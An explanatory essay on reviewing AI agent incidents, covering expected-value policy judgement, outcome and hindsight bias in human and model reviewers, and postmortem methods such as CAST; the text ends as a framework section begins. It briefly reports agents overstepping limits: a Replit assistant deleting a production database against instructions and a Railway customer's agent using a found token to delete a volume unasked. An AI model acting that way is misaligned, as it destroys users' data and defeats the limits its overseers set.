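# Reviewing AI agent incidents when the policy behind them may have been sound

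## Policies, acts and outcomes

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making purchases. An incident is an event in which an agent's actions lead to harm. Whoever reviews an incident has to decide whether the agent needs changing, and the harm alone is not enough to decide this, because an agent that acts without full knowledge will sometimes do harm even if nobody could have given it a better way of deciding. A company that discards a good way of deciding because it failed once will do worse afterwards.

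### An invented example

In this invented example, a company rents cloud storage in units called volumes and keeps paying for many that nobody uses. An agent looks for volumes that seem unused and deletes those with no owner listed in the company's records. Each deletion saves $50, but one in 2,000 destroys data that somebody still needed, which costs the company $20,000. That loss averages $10 per deletion, so the rule saves a net $40 per volume deleted, on average.

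The company could have given the agent a different rule. It could have dropped the check, or it could have had the agent ask a person before every deletion, which would cost $15 of that person's time per deletion and cut the errors to 1 in 10,000.

| Rule | Saving, less the cost of asking | Chance of destroying live data | Expected loss | Worth per volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an owner, then delete | $50 | 1 in 2,000 | $10 | +$40 |
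| Ask a person, then delete | $35 | 1 in 10,000 | $2 | +$33 |
| Delete without checking | $50 | 1 in 100 | $200 | −$150 |

Suppose the agent checks a volume, finds no owner and deletes it, and this destroys live data. A person would probably have caught the mistake. On these numbers, the agent was still right not to ask, because asking about every volume costs $15 each time and prevents $8 of expected loss.

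The ranking depends on the cost of a loss, L. Checking is worth 50 − L/2,000 dollars a volume and asking is worth 35 − L/10,000. They are equal when L/2,500 = 15, or L = $37,500, and asking is better above that. If a loss costs $100,000, checking earns nothing while asking still earns $25 a volume. A rule that suits old test data can therefore be wrong for a customer database.

### The terms

A policy is the rule or disposition that determines what an agent does, or how likely it is to take each action, in every situation it may meet. An act is one thing the agent did on one occasion. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, defines an agent as a policy that takes a task description and the current state of the system and produces a sequence of tool calls. A policy in this sense is what the agent tends to do, which may differ from the instructions in its manual.

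A trajectory is the full record of one run: what the agent saw, decided and did, and what came back. The return is the total value of what that run produced, counting gains and losses. The expected value of a policy is the average return over all the trajectories it could produce, each weighted by its probability. With π for the policy, τ for a trajectory and G for the return:

V(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · G(τ)

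For checked deletion the sum has two terms. The return is $50 in 1,999 cases out of 2,000 and $50 − $20,000 = −$19,950 in the remaining case. The average is $40, although no single run returns that amount. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction but scores each run between 0 and 1 for success at the task. Incident reviewers need a wider measure that also counts side effects, because a run can finish its task and still cause damage.

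A policy is sound if it is at least as good in expectation as the available alternatives, given what people could know when they adopted it. It is flawed if an available alternative beats it on the same terms. Sound and flawed policies both produce good and bad outcomes:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound policy** | The agent checks, deletes and saves $50 | The agent checks, finds no owner and destroys live data |
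| **Flawed policy** | The agent deletes unchecked and saves $50 | The agent deletes unchecked and destroys live data |

The top right cell holds the unlucky instance, in which the agent followed a sound policy and chance produced a bad outcome. The bottom left cell, where an unsound policy leads to a good outcome, is easier to overlook. Deleting without a check ends well 99 times in 100, and each of those runs brings in the same $50 as a checked deletion, so nobody opens an incident review for them. When a review does open, the reviewer already knows that something went wrong, and people tend to judge a decision more harshly for that reason alone, which is called outcome bias.

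A serious objection to judging by expected value is that averages can hide catastrophes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can look fine on average. The paper measures risk as the probability that the agent breaks a constraint times the expected severity when it does. This is an expected value, like the $10 above. The objection is strongest against plain success rates, which count a destroyed database as one failure among many, and weaker against averages that include each loss at its full cost. But it still applies if a single loss would bankrupt the company, because the company may not last long enough for an average over 2,000 volumes to be relevant.

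### Three senses of "defensible"

Someone who calls an agent's act defensible may mean that it was reasonable given the information the agent had, that it was better than the alternatives, or that the agent's instructions permitted it. In most ordinary work, an act that meets one of these standards also meets the others, and people switch between them without noticing.

An agent's action can be reasonable, permitted or the better option without being all three. Suppose the company has told the agent to ask before it deletes anything belonging to the finance department. The agent finds a finance volume, checks the records, sees no owner and deletes it. Its belief that nobody needed the volume was reasonable, and deleting was worth $40 against $33 for asking, but the deletion was forbidden. If the company instead tells the agent to delete every idle volume without checking for owners, the agent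 has permission for a policy that loses $150 a volume. If deletion is permitted but a loss costs $60,000, checked deletion is worth $20 and asking $29. An agent that deletes on good evidence then acts reasonably and within its instructions but does not take the better option.

The finance case also shows why it is hard to establish that overriding an instruction was "better". The company may have made an exception of finance because a loss there costs far more than $20,000, which the agent's calculation leaves out. An agent that overrides instructions whenever its own calculation favours doing so is also following a policy, and the harms of that policy go well beyond storage costs. Rabanser and colleagues mention a real incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

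*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, also treats these matters separately. The model acts reasonably if it relies on a sensible reading of the available information, even if that information later proves false, and a person who supplies false context takes on part of the responsibility for the harm. Anthropic generally holds the model to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what it is told to do, just as a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's orders. Askell and Carlsmith, the document's main authors, also ask the model to avoid actions that the people it answers to "would prohibit if asked", so an agent cannot assume that an action is permitted because no one has prohibited it.

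### Two kinds of chance

In the storage example, the bad luck comes from the agent's environment. Neither of the two volumes has traffic or a recorded owner, so they look the same to the agent, but one happens to hold live data. The agent would treat them the same way every time.

Chance also enters through the agent. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model in the same situation may therefore look up the owner on one run but not on the next. Suppose the storage agent skips its check on 1 volume in 20. Its policy is then a mixture, worth 0.95 × $40 − 0.05 × $150 = $30.50 a volume, which is less than the $33 from asking. It destroys live data about once in 1,000 deletions, and slightly more than half of those losses come from the 5% of volumes it did not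 check.

After one such loss somebody may well say that the agent nearly always checks and that this was a fluke. The draw was a fluke. The 1-in-20 probability was there beforehand, it applies again at the next volume and in every other copy of the agent, and somebody could have lowered it. That is why a rare bad action drawn from the agent's own probabilities belongs to the policy, and why the definition above includes how likely the agent is to do each thing. If the skipped check is written off as bad luck, it stays in place. (Splitting a given return into skill and luck takes further work, chiefly running the incident again.)

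An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop computing tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. They then turned off random sampling for three smaller models and ran each task three times. Two models became more consistent and one became less so, but even the two that improved still varied considerably. One of those two, OpenCUA, succeeded on 25.9% of its runs but solved only 18.0% of the tasks all three times.

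Another of their experiments falls between the two kinds of chance. They made cosmetic changes to the computer's environment that were irrelevant to the task, and the number of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time fell by a net 20. The environment an agent meets is a matter of chance in the world, but how much a cosmetic change reduces its performance is a property of its policy.

### Where a flaw can lie

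The flaw in a policy may lie in the agent's decision rule, in the permissions and instructions that the deployer (the company putting the agent to work) gave it, or in the developer's training of the model. In the example of the $60,000 loss, where asking is the better policy, if the agent deletes after its usual check, the flaw could be in any of the three. If the deployer had told the agent what a loss costs, the decision rule is at fault. If the deployer knew the figure and left it out, the instructions are at fault. If the developer trained the model on tasks that rewarded savings and never penalized lost data, the training is at fault, and the same flaw will probably appear at other companies.

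*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar division into system factors, which are choices in design and development; contextual factors, which include the tools available to the agent; and cognitive errors, which are failures in understanding information or making decisions. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, but they arise because of the system and the context, so a review that stops at "the agent misjudged" ends too early. According to the paper, the line between system and context can blur. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent, so reviewers have little settled practice to follow.

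A deletion in April 2026 at Railway, a cloud hosting company, can be examined at several levels. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, Abdelwahab reports that a customer's agent found an access token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, which is a fault in the decision. But the token also gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make clear which one to choose and made the broad token the easiest to get. The interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately with no way to undo it, while the same action on Railway's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. Railway recovered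 the data. The model's developer is better placed than a hosting company to determine whether training had made the model prone to such steps.

### A rule chosen for every sender

Anthropic's constitution is a real example of a developer choosing behaviour at the level of the policy. *Claude's new constitution*, the company's announcement of the text, explains that Anthropic uses it in training, so its reasoning is meant to shape what the models do. Anthropic argues that the model's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people write to it. In one passage, it asks the model to imagine that 1,000 different people have sent the same message, asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few senders may mean harm, but most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so the model should answer. It should be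 more hesitant if the message requests detailed instructions for making such gases at home.

The model cannot distinguish the one dangerous sender from the rest, just as the storage agent cannot distinguish the one live volume from the others that look like it. It has to choose one response for every sender, and the right choice depends on the possible harm and benefit. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only 1 sender in 1,000, or 1 in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. Declining at 1 in 1,000 has the higher expected value when the harm from that one sender exceeds the combined benefit to the other 999. Other tasks are fine to help with even if most senders mean harm, because those senders can do little damage or because the rest benefit a lot.

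Adopting such a rule means accepting some bad instances in advance. The constitution says that a model which avoids overcaution may sometimes do mildly harmful things, but that the model is not the only safeguard, so a miss does less harm, much as a backup would reduce the $20,000. Adopting the hard constraints, a short list of things the model must never do, means accepting errors in the other direction. Askell and Carlsmith expect that holding to them will be a mistake in a small number of edge cases and consider the reliability worth it.

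They also want the model to accept a somewhat worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance, especially in unfamiliar situations. A storage agent with that preference might ask a person every time, even when each loss costs $20,000, giving up $7 per volume to make a fifth as many errors. Its policy is flawed if judged on the dollar figures alone, so a reviewer would have to find out whether the deployer had wanted to pay for the caution before criticizing it.

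## How knowing the outcome distorts the review

A reviewer investigating a destroyed volume knows the outcome, which the agent could not have known when it sent the delete command. Besides outcome bias, this knowledge can cause hindsight bias, which raises the reviewer's estimate of how likely the loss was beforehand. Most of the evidence for both biases comes from psychological studies of people, but since 2024 researchers have begun to test language models too.

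### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of risky decisions, told them how each one turned out and asked them to rate the thinking behind it. In the first of five experiments, 20 students read 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another, identical up to that point, the man dies. Students rated each decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good than when it was bad.

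A student might suspect that a physician knew more than the description mentioned, and could then reasonably treat the patient's death as evidence of what the physician knew. To address this, Baron and Hershey ran a third experiment, in which a man chose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. The 40 students were told to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that the man knew nothing they didn't. They still rated the decision to gamble much higher when the gamble won. They even rated the man lower for taking the certain $200 if they learned that the gamble would have paid.

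Baron and Hershey asked eight students from the first experiment whether outcomes should affect the rating. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Four of the eight were sure they had ignored the outcomes, and their ratings also showed the bias. In a fourth experiment, the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes were relevant, and a smaller bias remained.

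The first experiment had only 20 students, so the size of the effect was uncertain. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, preregistered their hypotheses and repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Baron and Hershey's students had rated both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their first answer. In the replication, each person saw only one version, as an incident reviewer does.

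| Decision | Scale | Mean rating, good outcome | Mean rating, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses bypass (1988) | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses bypass (1988) | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Man takes the 80% gamble (1988) | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Physician chooses bypass (2023) | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient chooses bypass (2023) | −3 to 3 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the gap was 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients, both large by the usual conventions in psychology. But most participants thought they should take the outcome into account, so many of them may have meant something different by a good decision. Clearer evidence comes from the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count. Their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 1.1. Neither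 study included people who learned no outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from rating decisions lower after bad outcomes and how much from rating them higher after good ones.

Baron and Hershey suggest that people apply a sensible rule of thumb too widely. Bad outcomes often come from bad decisions, so an outcome is legitimate evidence when the reviewer knows little else. People are biased when they still give weight to the outcome after learning everything the decision-maker knew.

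### Hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe the experiment, he told people how a scenario ended and asked what probability others who did not know the ending would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that people who did not know the ending actually gave. The finding is one of the better-supported ones in psychology. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a review of hindsight bias for medical educators, mentions a count of more than 800 published articles on it.

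Hindsight bias makes a reviewer misjudge how foreseeable the event was. Outcome bias can distort the review even when the reviewer judges that correctly. In the storage example, checked deletion is worth $40 a volume and asking a person is worth $33. Suppose a reviewer sees the lost data and thinks the risk under each rule was about twice what it really was. Checked deletion now seems to be worth $30 and asking $31, so the reviewer concludes that the agent should have asked, even though its policy was sound.

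A written record of the error rate would correct this reviewer. It would help a reviewer with outcome bias less, because Baron and Hershey's students were given the probabilities and the outcome still influenced them.

### Experts and repeated decisions

Professional reviewers show the same effect. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases of anaesthetic injury and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

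Every case in that study was already an incident, so the bias does not depend on comparing a failure with a success. A company reviewing agents will therefore probably judge a deletion more harshly if it destroys a customer database than if it destroys a volume of old logs, even if the agent had the same information both times. The anaesthetists also judged care by their own sense of reasonable practice. According to PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a patient-safety summary published by the US government, Caplan and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of such implicit judgement. An explicit standard might reduce the effect, but they did not test one.

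Basketball provides evidence from repeated, high-stakes decisions. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, by Lefgren, Platt and Price, compared what professional coaches did after narrow wins and narrow losses. A one-point win or loss shows almost nothing about how good a team is, yet the coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. That figure comes from *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the researchers, which puts the sample at over 20,000 games. Coaches made more changes after close losses even when their team had been expected to lose and when the causes were outside its control. Meier, Flepp and Franck found the same jump in line-up changes in *Replication*.

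The changes seem to have done harm. BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again* reports that, in the researchers' model, they led to about one extra loss per team per season. The coaches also changed too little after narrow wins. A company that revises its agent's rules after every incident but never after a lucky escape makes both mistakes.

### Language models as judges

Companies increasingly use language models to grade agent trajectories because there are too many for people to read. There is no good evidence yet on how much knowing the outcome affects their grades. The obvious test would copy Caplan's by giving a model the same trajectory with two different endings and comparing its ratings of the decision, but nobody seems to have done this for agent incidents. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, a 2026 benchmark, covers 12 biases in model judges but not the effect of knowing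 the outcome. Several related experiments give mixed results.

Current models showed little pure hindsight bias in one study. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible results. The models estimated how likely a result was, first without knowing what happened and then after learning it, with an instruction to set the outcome aside. The estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell slightly after the models learned the outcome. Dropping the instruction raised the estimates by 3.9 percentage points for Sonnet and by 0.9 for Gemini at its higher effort setting, both below the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest meaningful shift. The items are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Estimating the chance of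 an everyday event is also very different from deciding whether an agent was at fault.

Models have done worse on a task closer to incident review. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that in 2024 Almeida and colleagues gave language models a study of hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility, and that the models showed much larger effects than people do. Those models are now old, so Jhang's better result could come from newer models or from an easier task.

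Nakayashiki's own experiment comes closest to testing for outcome bias in agents. It used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each with two tools. The logs showed that one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent picked the better tool and it failed by chance, but this one failure was never enough to make the other tool the better choice. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh copy of the same model read the lesson and the full log before choosing a tool for the next run. The copies chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, against 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

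The effect varied a lot between models. For six of the eleven, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, bad luck clearly affected the advice they passed on. For the other five, three Claude models and two from OpenAI, any effect was under 10 percentage points. Some of the effect may come from the prompt, which Nakayashiki took from an existing memory system and which calls for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures" after a failure. A model given that instruction is likely to recommend a change whether or not one is needed.

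A judge's explanation may not reveal the bias. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers attached irrelevant labels, such as a recent or an old date, to texts that models were comparing. The labels shifted the verdicts, but none of the models' justifications mentioned them. People are not much better at reporting what influenced them. In Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment, students became less willing to let a classmate choose for them after the classmate had lost a game of chance. Hardly any of those who reacted to the result gave it as their reason.

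### Hiding the outcome

The surest protection is to keep the outcome from the reviewer. Telling people to ignore it is much weaker, since even students who rejected outcomes in principle were swayed by them. Such instructions have mixed results with models. Jhang's models could set an outcome aside when told to. In Nakayashiki's study, adding three sentences that asked the model to judge the decision on what was known beforehand reduced the worse choices only from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral prompt, which was the same for successes and failures and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change, reduced them to 3.1%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) covers a different bias, the influence of earlier scores on a judge's own score, and reports that an explicit warning did not help on the task where it was tested.

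In the storage example, someone would cut the trajectory off just before the delete command. The reviewer would get the volume's traffic, the ownership records, the agent's reasoning and the costs, and would decide whether deleting was right. With a human reviewer, this takes a second person's time, because whoever removes the ending has to know it. With a model judge, it takes almost no extra work, because software can cut the trajectory and start a new session with no memory of the case.

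Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, had six models score single actions by an agent doing simulated household tasks, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. The models saw either the run only as far as that action or the whole run with the success label removed. In runs that succeeded, one model, JEV, gave the action an average score of 0.41 out of 1 when it saw the run so far and 0.59 when it saw the whole run. All six models gave higher scores on average when they saw the whole run. Later events can show what an earlier step was for, but they also reveal that the run succeeded, so some of the increase could be outcome bias.

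The wording of the question also made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues asked whether the task would succeed, JEV scored useful steps only 0.05 higher than actions in the same run that changed nothing. When they asked whether the action had helped, the gap was 0.36. A reviewer who has to see the whole record should therefore answer a question about the deletion itself, not about whether the run succeeded.

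Sometimes hiding the outcome defeats the purpose of the review. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, studied medical AI systems and let their judges see each patient's final diagnosis, because it exposes risks that everyone missed at the time. They hid everything else that happened after each decision. They also gave their model judge four rules against hindsight:

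- Judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it.
- Accept any alternative that a clinician could defend.
- Do not penalize a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
- Call the potential harm moderate or severe only if there is a credible consequence for this patient.

Chen and colleagues did not run the judge without these rules, so nobody knows how much the rules helped. The judge still called 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians. The physicians knew the diagnosis too, so hindsight alone does not explain the difference.

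A company can't hide the outcome from a reviewer who was on call that night, or from its own staff once everyone has heard about the lost database. An outside reviewer can solve this problem, but using one has drawbacks. Hiding the outcome also fails if the company reviews only incidents, because anyone who receives a file then knows that it ended badly.

### Mixing in successful runs

Reviewers who receive only failed runs know that the outcome was bad before they open the file. Mixing in successful runs prevents this, but they need to resemble the failed run so closely that reviewers can't pick out the failure from the facts before the decision. If the incident is a lost volume, the successful runs would be ones in which the agent deleted other idle volumes with no listed owner and caused no trouble.

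Seeing a decision end both ways probably reduces outcome bias without removing it. No one seems to have tested this directly in incident review, but Baron and Hershey's first experiment provides some indirect evidence. Their students saw both endings of each case, spaced well apart, and gave both the same rating 46% of the time, often because they remembered their earlier rating.

Mixing successful runs with failed ones also catches bad decisions that ended well. In Chen and colleagues' hospital cases, 55% of the runs that reached an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that physicians considered a moderate or severe risk to the patient. A review of only the failed diagnoses would have missed these decisions.

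Mixing in four successful runs for every failed one makes the reading five times as long. That is reasonable for a storage agent that makes thousands of similar deletions, especially if the company audits a sample of them anyway. For a one-off event, there are no comparable runs to mix in.

### Rating the decision first

A reviewer who will eventually need to know the outcome can still rate the decision first. They read the file up to the delete command, write down a rating and an estimate of the risk, and then read the rest. The first rating stays on record. To change it, the reviewer has to name a fact other than the data loss that justifies the change, such as an owner's name they overlooked in the records.

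The evidence for this is indirect. Aiyer and colleagues report that Sezer and colleagues (2016) found less outcome bias when people first considered what the decision-makers had intended. Trying to set the outcome aside may help even after a reviewer has learned it. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) had people estimate probabilities with the outcome in mind and then asked them to judge as if they did not know it, and the estimates came down. It is therefore worth asking a reviewer who knows the outcome for a foresight estimate, though a rating made without knowing it is safer.

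Having reviewers rate an incident before they learn the outcome takes little work beyond splitting the file, but it does not make them agree. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, ten people with clinical training rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was serious was only slightly better than chance. A company that relies on one blinded reviewer may avoid outcome bias but get a rating that depends on who the reviewer was, so important cases need several reviewers.

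The earliest possible rating is made when the company adopts the rule. If the company records then how often it expects checked deletion to destroy live data, a reviewer won't have to reconstruct that figure after a loss. This works only for risks that somebody thought of. It would not have helped at Railway, where nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

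## Reconstructing the incident

Before a reviewer can rate the storage agent's decision, somebody has to establish what the agent saw and did, who wrote its instructions and gave it access, and who kept the records it relied on. Aviation, medicine and software engineering have methods for this, designed with human mistakes in mind. These methods work well for finding conditions that make a loss more likely, but less well for recognizing a sound decision that ended badly.

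### What triggers a review

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from its guide to running large computer systems, lists common triggers for a review, including data loss of any kind, downtime above a set threshold, slow recovery and monitoring failures. Google advises teams to set the criteria before an incident, and anyone with a stake in an event can ask for a review. Under these rules, the storage company would review every lost volume. If the agent deletes 1,000 volumes a month, it would trigger a review about every two months even if its policy is sound.

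The law requires much less. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a survey from July 2026, compares three laws that oblige AI companies to report certain events:

| Law | Reportable events | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
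| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
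| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California's | 72 hours |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), which is also the source for the 72-hour deadline. An earlier version of the New York act set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

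A lost volume worth $20,000 would not qualify in California or New York, and in the EU it would qualify only if it counted as serious harm to property. The reportable events all involve harm that has already happened, except those under California's clause on deception, which New York copied. So if an agent deletes something without checking and no harm results, none of these laws requires a report. According to the survey, AI also lacks a widely adopted system for recording near misses, unlike older high-risk industries.

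A company can't rely on its software to notice every incident either. The survey cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The survey also leaves open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The storage agent would lose about six volumes a year, and a company that treats each loss as a separate incident may write six sets of fixes without noticing that it should have expected about that many losses.

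### The blameless postmortem

A postmortem is a written record of an incident, covering its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up work. It draws on logs, a timeline and the accounts of the people involved. In a blameless postmortem, reviewers ask why someone had incomplete or wrong information, without accusing anyone of behaving badly. At Google, reviewers assume that everyone "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". The result is a list of contributing causes and repairs, which senior engineers check for completeness before the team shares it.

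The main reason for leaving out blame is practical. John Allspaw, who brought the practice to the online marketplace Etsy, describes a cycle in which managers punish an engineer for an error, other engineers stop volunteering details, and managers then know less about how people really do the work. As a result, faults stay hidden and errors become more likely.

Apart from any problem with blame, many postmortems focus too narrowly on preventing a recurrence. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill*, an article on how software companies use these reviews, describes a typical one as an hour-long meeting that ends with the group asking how to be completely sure the incident never happens again. In an industry survey, 91% of respondents considered collecting fixes the core purpose of a postmortem. The storage company could be completely sure only if it stopped deleting volumes, because even asking a person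 every time would not prevent every loss. A group that takes the question literally will give up a net $40 a volume to avoid an expected loss of $10.

The article's researcher spent three months observing 12 engineers at a company that ran its reviews differently. The engineers spent more of the discussion on what each team had believed about the system and where those beliefs conflicted. In one case, a security engineer had disabled some options in shared networking software, and another team's routine update then caused an outage. The review found that the security team had no data on who was using which version. That information had become worth collecting only as the system grew, so the gap was not due to neglect.

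### Just culture

Some acts deserve punishment, and a review that rules out all punishment will have trouble dealing with an engineer who knowingly endangers people. "Just culture" refers to attempts to separate acts that deserve punishment from those that don't. In a 2013 post on his blog, Kitchen Soap, Allspaw describes it as an effort to balance safety and accountability.

The psychologist James Reason proposed a sequence of questions for deciding how much a person is to blame for an unsafe act. To answer them, the reviewer needs an account of the act, the procedures in force, and the person's training and record. Did the person intend the harm? Were they impaired? Did they knowingly break a procedure that was workable and clear? Would someone else with similar training and experience have done the same in the same circumstances? If the answer to this last question, known as the substitution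 test, is yes, blaming the individual makes little sense. The possible findings range from sabotage to "blameless error".

With an agent, a reviewer can actually make the substitution by giving another model the same information and seeing what it does. If the substitute is a copy of the same model, agreement shows only that the act was typical of the policy. A different model makes a better comparison, but the test still compares the agent with its peers, and soundness depends on the best available alternative. If every agent on the market deleted volumes without checking, an agent that did the same would pass the test while losing $150 a volume. An agent that checked and then deleted would fail if all the others asked a person first, even if it earned $7 a volume more than they did.

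David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American healthcare, sorts behaviour into three categories. Human error is an unintended slip, and the manager should console the person. At-risk behaviour is a choice whose risk the person did not see or wrongly thought justified, and it calls for coaching. Reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and it calls for discipline. The category depends on the choice, not the damage, which gives some protection against outcome bias.

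Marx's responses fit agents badly. An agent that skips its ownership check on 1 volume in 20 seems to have made a slip, but consoling it, as Marx recommends for slips, would not change how it handles the next volume. Neither scheme has an obvious verdict for an instance that took a justified risk that turned out badly. Reason's mildest finding is still an "error", and none of Marx's categories fits.

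### HFACS and CAST

Investigators of air accidents often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann published in 2000. The evidence from a crash goes in, and the analyst looks for failures at four levels:

- unsafe acts, such as slips, poor decisions and broken rules
- preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue or bad weather
- unsafe supervision, such as planning a flight with the wrong crew
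- organizational influences, such as budgets and procedures

Investigators can count the resulting codes across many accidents to see, for example, whether poor scheduling recurs. They learn much less from coding a single accident. An analyst who thinks the pilot decided reasonably has no code for that and can only leave the first level empty.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a different approach called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller is anyone or anything that directs a process, such as a pilot, manager, regulator or piece of software. Each controller acts on a picture of the process built from feedback, and that picture can be wrong. The analyst uses a timeline, the system's design and each controller's responsibilities to work out why each controller's actions made sense at the time. The analyst then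 identifies weaknesses in the system as a whole and recommends fixes. CAST suits AI agents well because it treats people and software in the same way.

### A lost volume, step by step

Suppose the storage agent has destroyed a volume holding data for a report that a sales team runs once a quarter. A CAST review could go like this:

1. Define the loss, the hazard and the limit that should have held. The loss is $20,000 of live data. The hazard is a delete command reaching a volume that somebody needs, and the limit is that no such command should go through. The analyst also writes a plain timeline: the agent saw no recent traffic, found no listed owner and deleted the volume.
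2. Draw the control structure. The infrastructure team sets the agent's rule, the agent sends commands to the cloud provider, and office staff maintain the ownership records. The agent receives traffic figures and owners' names. The infrastructure team receives a monthly total of savings but hears about a loss only when somebody complains.
3. Ask why each controller acted as it did. The agent treated the volume as unused because both signals pointed that way. The office staff had removed the owner's name when that person left the company, as their procedure requires. The infrastructure team knew that the records had gaps and had accepted a loss rate of 1 in 2,000.
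4. Examine how the parts work together. The staff clear a name because a person has left, and the agent reads the blank as a sign that nobody needs the data. Each practice is reasonable alone, but together they put departed employees' data at risk.
5. Recommend changes. When somebody leaves, their manager could name a new owner for each of their volumes.

The review has found something worth fixing, even though nothing here suggests that the agent decided badly. If departures cause half of all losses, the new procedure could save up to $5 per deletion, or $5,000 a month at 1,000 deletions, minus the cost of the managers' time. CAST produces recommendations but doesn't estimate what they would cost or save, so somebody has to do this calculation afterwards.

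The reconstruction may also reveal a better policy. Suppose the records include the date each owner's name was removed, and the agent could have read it. Volumes that lost their owner recently may be riskier than the rest. Let p be the chance that such a volume holds live data. If asking a person still prevents four losses in five, it saves 0.8 × $20,000 × p, or $16,000p, on average and costs $15. If p is above about 1 in 1,070, a policy of asking about these volumes alone would therefore beat the one the company had.

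The old policy would be flawed only if the company could have known this when adopting it. After the loss, the removal date will seem like a more obvious clue than it was at the time.

### A framework for agent incidents

The framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, adapts this tradition to AI. Its system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors serve as hypotheses, each with its own evidence. Applied to the storage agent, they look like this:

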